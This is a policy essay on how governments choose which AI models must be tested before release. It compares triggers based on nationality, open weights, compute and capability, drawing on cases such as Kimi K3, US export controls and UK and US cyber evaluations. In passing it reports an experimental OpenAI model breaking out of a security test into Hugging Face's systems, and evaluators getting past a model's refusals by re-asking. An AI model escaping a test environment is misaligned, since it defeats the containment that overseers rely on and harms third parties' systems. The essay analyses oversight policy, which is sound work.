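# Origin-based and capability-based triggers for mandatory pre-deployment AI testing

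## What a testing trigger is and how to judge one

Pre-deployment testing evaluates an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the developer releases or uses it. A government that wants to make such testing compulsory has to specify which models need it, because developers release far more models than the world's few qualified evaluators could examine. The trigger is the rule that picks out those models, which are called covered models.

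The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made the choice of trigger a practical matter. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, opened the model to users of its own service on 16 July and published it for anyone to download on 27 July. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reported that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest downloadable model up to then. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* attributes the alarm among American security officials to K3's combination of sophisticated coding, free download, low cost and lack of guardrails. A government that wanted to require a test before release would have had to decide whether to base the requirement on the model's Chinese origin, its availability for download, the scale of its training, or whether it can do dangerous things.

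The answer may make little difference for K3, because there is a case for testing it on each of those grounds. It matters for the next model, which may be Chinese and harmless, or American, unavailable for download and much more dangerous than K3.

Officials in Washington moved between several answers within about three weeks. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described signs that the administration might ban advanced Chinese models, which would make nationality the deciding factor. By 24 July, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration was defending downloadable models in general while accusing Moonshot of copying from Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. In August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House's AI framework relies on voluntary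 cooperation with developers and leaves out open models, so releasing a model openly exempts it.

### Trigger, test and remedy

A testing law has three parts, which people often confuse when they argue about it. The trigger determines which models must be tested. The test is what the testers do with those models. The remedy is what the government does after a bad result. It may publish the finding, delay the release until the developer fixes the problem, or block the release.

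American law on lead in toys clearly separates the trigger from the test. The trigger is that a product is intended for children aged 12 or under. The test is a laboratory measurement of the lead in any part a child can reach. The limit is 100 parts per million, and a product that fails cannot legally be sold. Nobody has to measure the lead in a toy to know that the law covers it.

Much of the argument over K3 went from trigger to remedy without the step in between, measuring the model. A Just Security essay that favours regulation over a ban lists the measures officials floated, including an emergency declaration restricting commercial dealings in Chinese models, a ban on their use in government systems, and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. These remedies follow directly from a nationality trigger, so a harmless Chinese model would be treated the same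 as a dangerous one.

The governments' own testers did something close to the opposite. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined K3 while it was available only through Moonshot's service. Their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which put K3 well below the leading American models at hacking, appeared on 23 July, and Moonshot posted the weights four days later as planned. That was a test whose only visible remedy was publication. (CAISI took over from the earlier US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, as its parent agency NIST records. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).)

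Keeping the parts separate also helps answer a common objection to testing, that it would deprive people of useful models, because that is mostly an objection to blocking. The objection has some force. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese downloadable model after the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, according to Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. A rule that only required test results to be published would have left the Chinese model available.

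### Weights, releases and copies

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters (K3 has 2.8 trillion). During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights using vast amounts of text and other data until the model predicts well, and the weights then hold much of what the model has learned, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough hardware can run the model and alter it.

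The developer of a closed model, such as GPT or Claude, keeps control of the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed host. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for download. People often call such models "open source", but a model properly called that also comes with enough information and code for outsiders to study how it was made. Most companies that publish weights keep their training data secret.

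Whether a model is open or closed matters for safety because it affects who controls the safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. The developer of a closed model can restrict users and tighten safeguards as new dangers appear, or shut the service off. Hall notes that people who have downloaded an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall the model once thousands of people have copied it.

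People who download these models also train them further on new material, merge them with other models, or compress them to fit smaller machines. The original is called the base model, and the result is a derivative. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged building a product on a Moonshot model, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS. To cover derivatives, a trigger must specify whether such a product counts as Chinese or American and whether its training cost includes what Moonshot spent. Most proposals start with the original developer and give little attention to everyone downstream.

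Distillation is another way to build on someone else's work. A developer trains a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, only its answers, which are available through an ordinary account. A developer can therefore distill a closed model without its owner's consent, as the White House accused Moonshot of doing to Anthropic.

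Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Current legal thresholds are around 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A developer knows the rough figure before training begins because it has to budget for the computers. An outsider can estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the chips and how long they ran. Both estimates are difficult for K3 because NVIDIA's page for the model lists the size of the text and image data as undisclosed, and Moonshot has not disclosed its training chips.

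Capability is harder to determine than any of this. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability, in cyberattack for instance, at which some duty begins. But the measurement depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out everything a model can do. When UK AISI and CAISI compared K3 with closed American models, they ran the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. The measurement also depends on the software around the model. A "harness" that lets a model run code and open files can turn a chatbot into an agent that acts by itself, so a score applies to the model and its tools together.

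### The definition

The fullest account of how to draw such lines comes from a study that California's governor requested in September 2024, the month of the veto of the state's first major bill on advanced models. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, define a threshold as a simple decision rule. The regulator takes a quantity of interest, compares it with a set value, and gives closer scrutiny to whatever exceeds the value. In symbols, the rule covers a model *m* when

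*q*(*m*) > *v*

where *q* is the quantity, such as training compute, and *v* the value, such as 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

A trigger is the same kind of rule, except that it can also test for attributes, such as nationality and form of release. Attributes don't come in amounts, so the test is a match instead of a numerical comparison. The rule covers *m* when its developer's country is on a list, or when its weights are available for download. Everything else works the same way, and a legislature can still go wrong in two separate ways, by picking the wrong value or the wrong quantity. Raising 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> corrects only a wrong value. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want regulators to have the power to replace the metric as well as update the number.

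They sort thresholds into four families, based on properties of the developer (such as number of employees), the cost of development, the model, and its impact once people use it. Nationality belongs with the developer, training compute with cost, and measured capability with the model. Form of release has no obvious place in this scheme because it is a decision the developer makes about a finished model. The same weights can go from closed to open from one day to the next, as K3's did at the end of July. That makes form of release an odd basis for a rule, though perhaps a useful one, because the developer loses control of the model when the weights are released.

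### Five standards

Any trigger will produce both missed models, which are dangerous but not selected for testing, and needless tests, which are imposed on models that pose no serious danger. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) discuss the same errors in audits, calling them false negatives and false positives, and point out that people differ in how much of each they will tolerate. Lowering the threshold of a numerical trigger reduces missed models but increases needless tests. Reducing both requires basing the trigger on a quantity that tracks danger more closely.

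For open-weight models, failing to test a dangerous model is probably a worse error than testing a harmless one, because the release is permanent. But needless tests also take up the time of scarce evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide specialise in testing the most advanced models, and while they are testing a harmless model they can't examine a dangerous one. Brundage and colleagues also warn that small companies might abandon a product rather than go through an audit, and that a flood of compulsory work would tempt auditors to produce poor reports.

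Needless tests are easier to count than missed models, because a needless test leaves a record that someone ran it and found nothing. A missed model leaves no such record unless someone tests models that the trigger left out, or harm follows. Any regime that tests only covered models will therefore tend to look better than it is.

The third standard is how easily a developer can change the feature that the trigger depends on without changing the model's abilities. This can happen even when the developer isn't trying to evade the trigger. Early rules for advanced models relied on the compute used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Developers then got more of their gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from success and failure at tasks, and from giving a finished model more computing time per question. Brundage and colleagues observe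 that pre-training compute lost much of its meaning as a measure as a result. If ordinary engineering can weaken a trigger in this way, the trigger will not stop a developer who intends to evade it.

Triggers also differ in how early they can be assessed. The developer's nationality is known before training, and planned compute can be estimated then. Capability can be measured only once a model exists, and the number of users only after release. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers prepare better when they learn early that a rule covers them, and that a regulator can hardly impose a duty that falls due before anyone knows who must meet it. A fact that emerges only after release therefore cannot trigger a pre-release test, however informative it is. Capability triggers are also circular, because someone has to test a model to learn whether it is capable enough to need a test.

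The last standard is whether anyone can enforce the trigger, which requires both a way to check the facts and power over the developer. A regulator can easily confirm that K3 is downloadable and that Moonshot is in Beijing, but may have no way to make Moonshot do anything. With a domestic developer, the regulator has that power but may find the facts harder to check. Outsiders can rerun an evaluation, but verifying training compute may require monitoring the computers themselves. Letting developers decide whether the rule applies to them is risky. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York under which companies judged their own coverage, and widespread "null compliance" followed.

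### Cheap readings and accurate ones

A trigger can be easy to check but a poor guide to danger. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had removed hacking data before release. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026), Moonshot said it took cyber-related material out of both the training data and the reinforcement-learning exercises while keeping general coding skill. The new model has the same developer as K3 and is about the same size, in what Moonshot calls the 3-trillion-parameter class, and its weights were also to be public. Triggers based on the developer's nationality or the release of weights would treat the two models identically, and a trigger based on size would treat them almost identically.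 But if Moonshot's account is right, the models differ in hacking ability, a danger that testing is meant to catch.

The hard part of applying a capability-based trigger is establishing whether a model meets it. Skill at coding carries over to hacking, and a company's description of its training data does not measure what the model can do. To measure K3, UK AISI and CAISI tested it on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. They gave it ten attempts, each with an allowance of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). They also ran 41 tasks in attacking the software inside the Chrome browser. They called the result preliminary because the way K3 was hosted had limited them to a selection of their tests. Such a measurement is far better evidence of danger than a company's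 address, but it requires specialists, computing time and access to the model, and K3 was already in public use when they obtained it.

Brundage and colleagues prefer a definition based on performance, covering general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They concede that cruder proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for the companies concerned. They also acknowledge that their definition could miss a specialised system that is dangerous in one field but scores poorly on general tests.

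### Combining triggers

A legislature can combine triggers. Triggers joined by "or" cover any model that meets at least one condition, so each added trigger can catch models the others miss but can also cause needless tests. Joining them by "and" has the reverse effect. Brundage and colleagues suggest using "or" to close the hole in their definition, with one threshold for general ability and others for particular dangers. UK AISI in effect used "and" when it chose two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for a study of hacking ability because each was a candidate to lead open-weight models in that skill when it came out.

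The European Union's AI Act starts with training compute, then lets the regulator consider other criteria, including capability evaluations and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also raise an alert about a model that does not meet the numerical criteria.

Triggers can also run in sequence, with a simple one first and a more demanding one for the models it catches. Bommasani and colleagues think that if regulators use training compute at all, it should be as an initial filter, never as the sole criterion. The weakness of a sequence is that a small model with a dangerous speciality can fall below the compute threshold and never reach the evaluators who would have recognised it. The first threshold should therefore be low enough to let in many harmless models, which is tolerable only if the next stage can dismiss them quickly. Brundage and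 colleagues propose something similar for audits, with regulators who have enough technical knowledge to grant exemptions quickly.

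## Which models governments test today

The closest thing to a pure capability trigger now in use is American and voluntary for developers. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability and choose the score that makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, consults other officials and then decides whether a model qualifies. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

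In the rule *q*(*m*) > *v*, *q* is a model's skill at cyberattack. The public does not know which tests measure *q* or what the value of *v* is. The definition depends only on this skill, not on the developer's country, training compute or whether the weights can be downloaded. It would therefore exclude a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its early release to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. Government testers may therefore see a model well before the public does. Under Section 3(c), the framework cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

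Officials finished the framework in early August and went over it with companies in staff-level meetings. They do not plan to publish it, and only participating companies will learn the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Its scope is known only through leaks. Axios reported that companies may submit closed models for review under agreed security terms, and that the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or for the open Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

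That leaves some doubt about an American developer who plans to publish weights but hasn't yet done so. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the national-security law site Lawfare, Conner (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question. If the leaks are right, the working rule is that the framework covers a model if it is closed, its developer has chosen to submit it, and it exceeds a secret score.

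### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted access to two closed Anthropic models without relying on any framework. It sent the company a secret letter telling it to deny all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody.

The legal basis was export control. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" notice, by which the Commerce Department tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The department cited two provisions:

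- Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which concerns military-intelligence uses and users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Neither fits well. Section 744.22 covers particular countries and uses, while the letter covered nearly every foreigner in the world and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models served. A more basic question is whether using a chatbot counts as an export at all. The regulations treat handing technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"), but only if the technology is *released*. A foreigner who types a question into Fable gets an answer, not the weights or the source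 code. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

Commerce would probably reply that access amounts to release because it makes distillation possible. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that engineers can likewise recover source code from a compiled program, slowly and imperfectly, yet the regulations exclude compiled programs from the deemed-export rule. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce's position does not follow from the statute or the regulations. Commerce might have had a stronger case if model weights had their own entry on the export-control list, but the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created one.

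Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce regularly sends such letters to American firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. But those letters concern particular customers, and the essay calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The letter named two products of one company, so it is hard to describe as a rule for choosing models. Anthropic said the government was worried about jailbreaks, which are ways of talking a model out of its safeguards, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other developers' models. If so, the government restricted two models but not others with the same weaknesses. Just Security mentions speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. The restrictions did involve nationality, but that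 of the users rather than the developer.

The controls ended on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its customers the next day, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that the model had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), but another developer could not prepare for a standard like that.

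### Why critics call it licensing

In the Lawfare article, Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* contains the full argument. A licensing authority sets the standard a product must meet and decides when it may go on sale. Conner argues that the White House now does both for the most advanced models, and also decides who gets them early, all without statutory authority.

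The main evidence after Fable is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners. It said that the government had asked for this and knew who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned open access. By 8 July, the administration had reportedly approved a broad launch. OpenAI had agreed to the delay, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market.

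Secrecy adds to the pressure on developers to take part. With a classified benchmark, a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by participating, as the newsletter hightechir notes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Participating can also bring a commercial advantage, since the government helps pick the trusted partners.

Conner's argument is convincing about incentives but weaker as a description of a system. Both cases predate the finished framework, and two cases in a month don't establish how the government will treat future models. Conner also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. As a remedy, Conner proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review.

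More importantly for the choice of trigger, the threat works only because Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that run their models as a service and can therefore switch them off. Commerce has no similar power over published weights, and the export regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated. So even if the framework is in effect a licensing requirement, it applies only to American developers of closed models.

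### The September accord and its auditors

The administration has since added a second voluntary scheme. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a safety accord that includes independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). A White House task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, took up the work. (Trump has told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for advising on how the government should handle AI (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models themselves. The report's scope is broader than that of the executive order, whose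 only test is for hacking.

The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board-level review by the same date. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

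This scheme covers the six companies that signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. None of the published commitments includes a score or compute figure for deciding which of a company's models the auditor will examine. That could be an advantage, since Meta and Nvidia both publish model weights, and an auditor hired to examine the whole company might include those models. But an auditor could also spend a year on paperwork without testing any models.

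### CAISI's two routes to a model

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testers, can get hold of a model by agreement or by downloading it.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that CAISI has since renegotiated the terms to match the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the agreements allow evaluation before and after release, and that developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Models are selected for testing because their developer signed an agreement, and signing is voluntary.

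CAISI can test a downloadable model without anyone's permission, as it did in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has no published rule for choosing such models, though prominence and Chinese origin have clearly played a part.

CAISI's position has become less settled. Under its new name, it is still industry's main government contact for testing, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. But in November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. These concerns are practical as well as constitutional, because testing is voluntary and a developer who thinks the results will go to political staff has a reason to hand over less.

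### UK AISI and the tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

UK AISI also tests closed models with the developer's consent and open models after downloading them, because no British law obliges developers to submit their models. It has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. In controlled tests, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when told to and given network access. The same work would take human professionals days.

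AISI chooses which open-weight models to test by their likely skill at hacking. On that basis, in the summer of 2026 it selected GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Zhipu, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It published the results in the second half of July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2 had been available since June.

The evaluators used 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst might manage to others that require ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older.

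They also ran GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro ten times on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network, which UK AISI and CAISI later used to test K3. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading models even at its release. AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

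That lag is probably a slight overestimate, because the evaluators made no special effort to elicit the best performance. Safeguards were barely an obstacle, since the evaluators got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. The figures cover only hacking, and they don't predict how soon open models will match the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of K3 a week after Moonshot launched the model as a service. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. TechInformed noted that the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so K3 was further behind the American models than the step counts suggest.

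K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished it in six and seven of theirs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path to the end, so a real network would be harder to attack.

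On 41 tasks that involved attacking the software inside Chrome, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never managed to run any code it chose on the victim's machine, which is the most serious result an attacker can get from a flaw in that software. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

These are the best public measurements of what downloadable models can do in an attack. They indicate that K3 was the strongest open model of its time at hacking but was well behind the closed models. GLM-5.2 had been available for weeks when its results came out, so no finding could have prevented the release of its weights. K3's results came before its weights only because Moonshot chose to run the model as a service for eleven days first. Moonshot was free to publish the weights on 16 July, which would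 have left no time for testing before their release.

### The European Union

A developer covered by the EU's AI Act can't refuse testing. The trigger is mainly training compute, with a starting threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and it applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover those that pose what it calls systemic risk, so publishing the weights doesn't exempt a model from these rules.

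In the EU, the developer does most of the compulsory testing and doesn't need the government's approval before release. It has to evaluate the model, which includes attacking it as an adversary would, and reduce the risks it finds. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these duties, may check afterwards by running its own evaluation or appointing independent experts to do it. It can do this when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or when there is a systemic risk to investigate, for instance after a warning from the scientific panel. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that denies it access.

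The Act does not give other EU agencies, such as the cybersecurity agency ENISA, comparable power to test models. Some member states are building their own capacity. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI security institute, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026).

### China

China requires companies to clear generative AI services, rather than models, with the state before launch. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, set this requirement for services offered to the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that covers public chatbots. A company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it can launch such a service. It does the assessment itself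 or hires someone to do it, and regulators review the file and can try out the model.

The test mostly covers what the model says. In 2024, a Chinese standards committee issued technical requirements that called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Assessors had to check at least 1,000 answers by hand, and at least 90% of those had to be acceptable. The requirements included nothing like the simulated attack that K3 went through, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at breaking into networks.

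As worded, the Measures don't cover published weights. They exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, and posting weights on a download site isn't obviously offering a service. Many published Chinese models have probably been through the content test anyway, because companies such as Moonshot also run chatbots in China, which they have to file for. A laboratory that only published weights could skip the test.

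The rules apply again when someone in China builds a public service on downloaded weights. Under the 2024 requirements, such a service had to use a base model already on file with the regulators. For users in other countries, China's rules provide no check on what the weights can do.

### Rules that sort by origin without naming it

None of these rules mentions the developer's nationality. Several of them produce a list of models that looks as if they did.

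| Scheme | What the wording selects | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Models above a secret hacking score | American developers of closed models who take part |
| September accord | Companies that sign | Six American companies |
| CAISI agreements | Developers that sign | Five American developers |
| CAISI tests of downloadable models | No published rule | Mainly prominent Chinese models |
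| UK AISI tests of open-weight models | Likely leaders at hacking | Chinese models in summer 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Mainly training compute, for models on the EU market | Developers from any country |
| China's Interim Measures | Services to the public in China | Almost entirely Chinese developers |

The best open-weight models in the summer of 2026 were Chinese, so a list of Chinese models doesn't prove that a testing rule depends on origin. UK AISI's reason to test K3 was a claim that it led open models at hacking. That reason would still have applied if Nvidia had published K3, so UK AISI's rule only happens to coincide with origin.

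The American framework, by contrast, excludes openly published models such as K3, regardless of who made them. Among closed models, the dividing line is origin. If Moonshot had kept K3's weights private, the model would have been eligible, but only developers who want to be on good terms with Washington are likely to volunteer. "China doesn't care about that," a person familiar with the discussions told Axios. The September accord and CAISI's agreements also cover only developers who sign them, so they divide developers in the same way.

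China's rules depend on where a model's users are. Since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, nearly all the providers that have to file are Chinese.

At CAISI, a model's origin affects when it is tested and on whose terms. An American developer with an agreement can submit a model before release, with its safeguards off. CAISI usually tests Chinese models after their public release and publishes the results. An American company that released weights without an agreement would be in the same position as Zhipu, with no agreed time for the US government to examine the model before release.

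## Developer nationality as the trigger

A law that requires testing of Chinese developers' models has to define "Chinese", which can refer to at least four facts about a developer. Those facts can indicate different countries, so nationality is harder to apply as a trigger than it looks from undisputed cases such as Moonshot.

### Four meanings of origin

The simplest test of a developer's nationality is where the company is incorporated. This is easy to look up, but founders can change it. The Chinese founders of Manus, an AI agent that became famous in early 2025, moved the business to Singapore that summer, so by this test it was no longer Chinese.

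Ownership and control are harder to change. A rule based on shares and voting rights would treat a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba as Chinese. It would also have to specify how large a stake counts and how to treat an American start-up with a Chinese investor.

A law could instead define origin by where a model was trained. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres, where they could use Nvidia chips that they couldn't get in China. This standard would make those models Malaysian or Singaporean, which isn't what policymakers in Washington mean by origin. But if a bill covered models "developed in" China, the companies could argue that it didn't apply to these ones.

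The remaining criterion is whose law can compel the developer. This is closest to the actual worry, that officials in Beijing could order a company to change a model or hand over data and the company couldn't refuse, but it is also the hardest to look up. After Meta agreed to buy Manus at the end of 2025, China's commerce ministry announced a review of the deal, although Manus had already moved from China to Singapore.

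None of the four settles the status of an American product built on Chinese weights. The country-of-origin label on such a product can obscure what it came from, according to Cisco research reported in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026).

### The rules on technology transactions

American law already has a definition that combines three of these meanings. In May 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13873, which lets the Commerce Department block or attach conditions to deals in information and communications technology that involve a "foreign adversary". The department's rules (15 CFR part 791) define the term as a foreign government or person that the Secretary of Commerce has found responsible for "a long-term pattern or serious instances of conduct significantly adverse" to American security. The list issued in 2021 named China (with Hong Kong), Cuba, Iran, North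 Korea, Russia and Nicolás Maduro's regime in Venezuela.

The rules apply to technology, wherever the computers are located, if the person who designed, developed, manufactured or supplied it is "owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of" an adversary. That includes companies incorporated or headquartered in a listed country, companies elsewhere that such people control, and anyone acting on the adversary's orders.

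The definition also includes citizens of a listed country who are not U.S. citizens or permanent residents. Under a literal reading, a Chinese engineer on a work visa at OpenAI could bring GPT under the rules. Commerce faced the same problem in its rule on cars, which provides that an employee's citizenship alone does not bring a product under the rule.

Commerce first used these powers for an outright ban in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. It barred the company from selling its software in the United States and, from the end of September, from updating the software of existing customers. Kaspersky had an American subsidiary in Massachusetts, but Commerce based the ban on Russia's jurisdiction over the parent company. It argued that the Russian government could use the software to collect data or install malware, or could order the company to withhold updates.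 Commerce didn't have to prove that any of this had happened. Kaspersky complained that the decision rested on theoretical concerns rather than an evaluation of its products.

The rule on connected vehicles followed in January 2025. It bans certain Chinese and Russian software in cars from model year 2027 and communications hardware from model year 2030. Carmakers have to declare that their supply chains comply. As in the previous case, Commerce based the ban on origin and did not require anyone to examine the software for anything malicious.

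Both precedents also involve a continuing connection to the supplier. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and takes regular updates from the company, and a connected car exchanges data with outside servers. DeepSeek's own chatbot creates a similar connection, because users' conversations go to the company's servers. Someone who runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server has no such connection, since the weights don't transmit data by themselves and change only if the person running them changes them. The vehicle rule also exempts open-source software if all the human-readable source code is available. Published weights probably wouldn't meet that condition, but the exemption suggests that Commerce worries less about software that buyers can inspect.

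### What Washington has proposed for Chinese models

In the summer of 2025 Commerce circulated draft rules that would have turned its supply-chain powers on Chinese open models, as Axios learned from a source close to the administration. The public has never seen the text. The White House also considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. The NSA and the White House cyber office considered an advisory to discourage their use. Officials who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation killed all three. (A plan to put DeepSeek on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, got as far as an interagency panel's approval before the administration held off, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.)

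Kimi K3 revived the idea in July 2026. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, lists the measures under consideration as sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. According to the Times, OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has rejected bans. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta opposed restrictions, and the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power. The security argument may still be right, but his view is a reason to check who benefits from a given definition of origin.

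One measure did take effect. In an order dated 24 July and published in October, the Department of Homeland Security told civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", though agencies can ask for exceptions. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) gives the department's reasons as data protection and the risk of malware.

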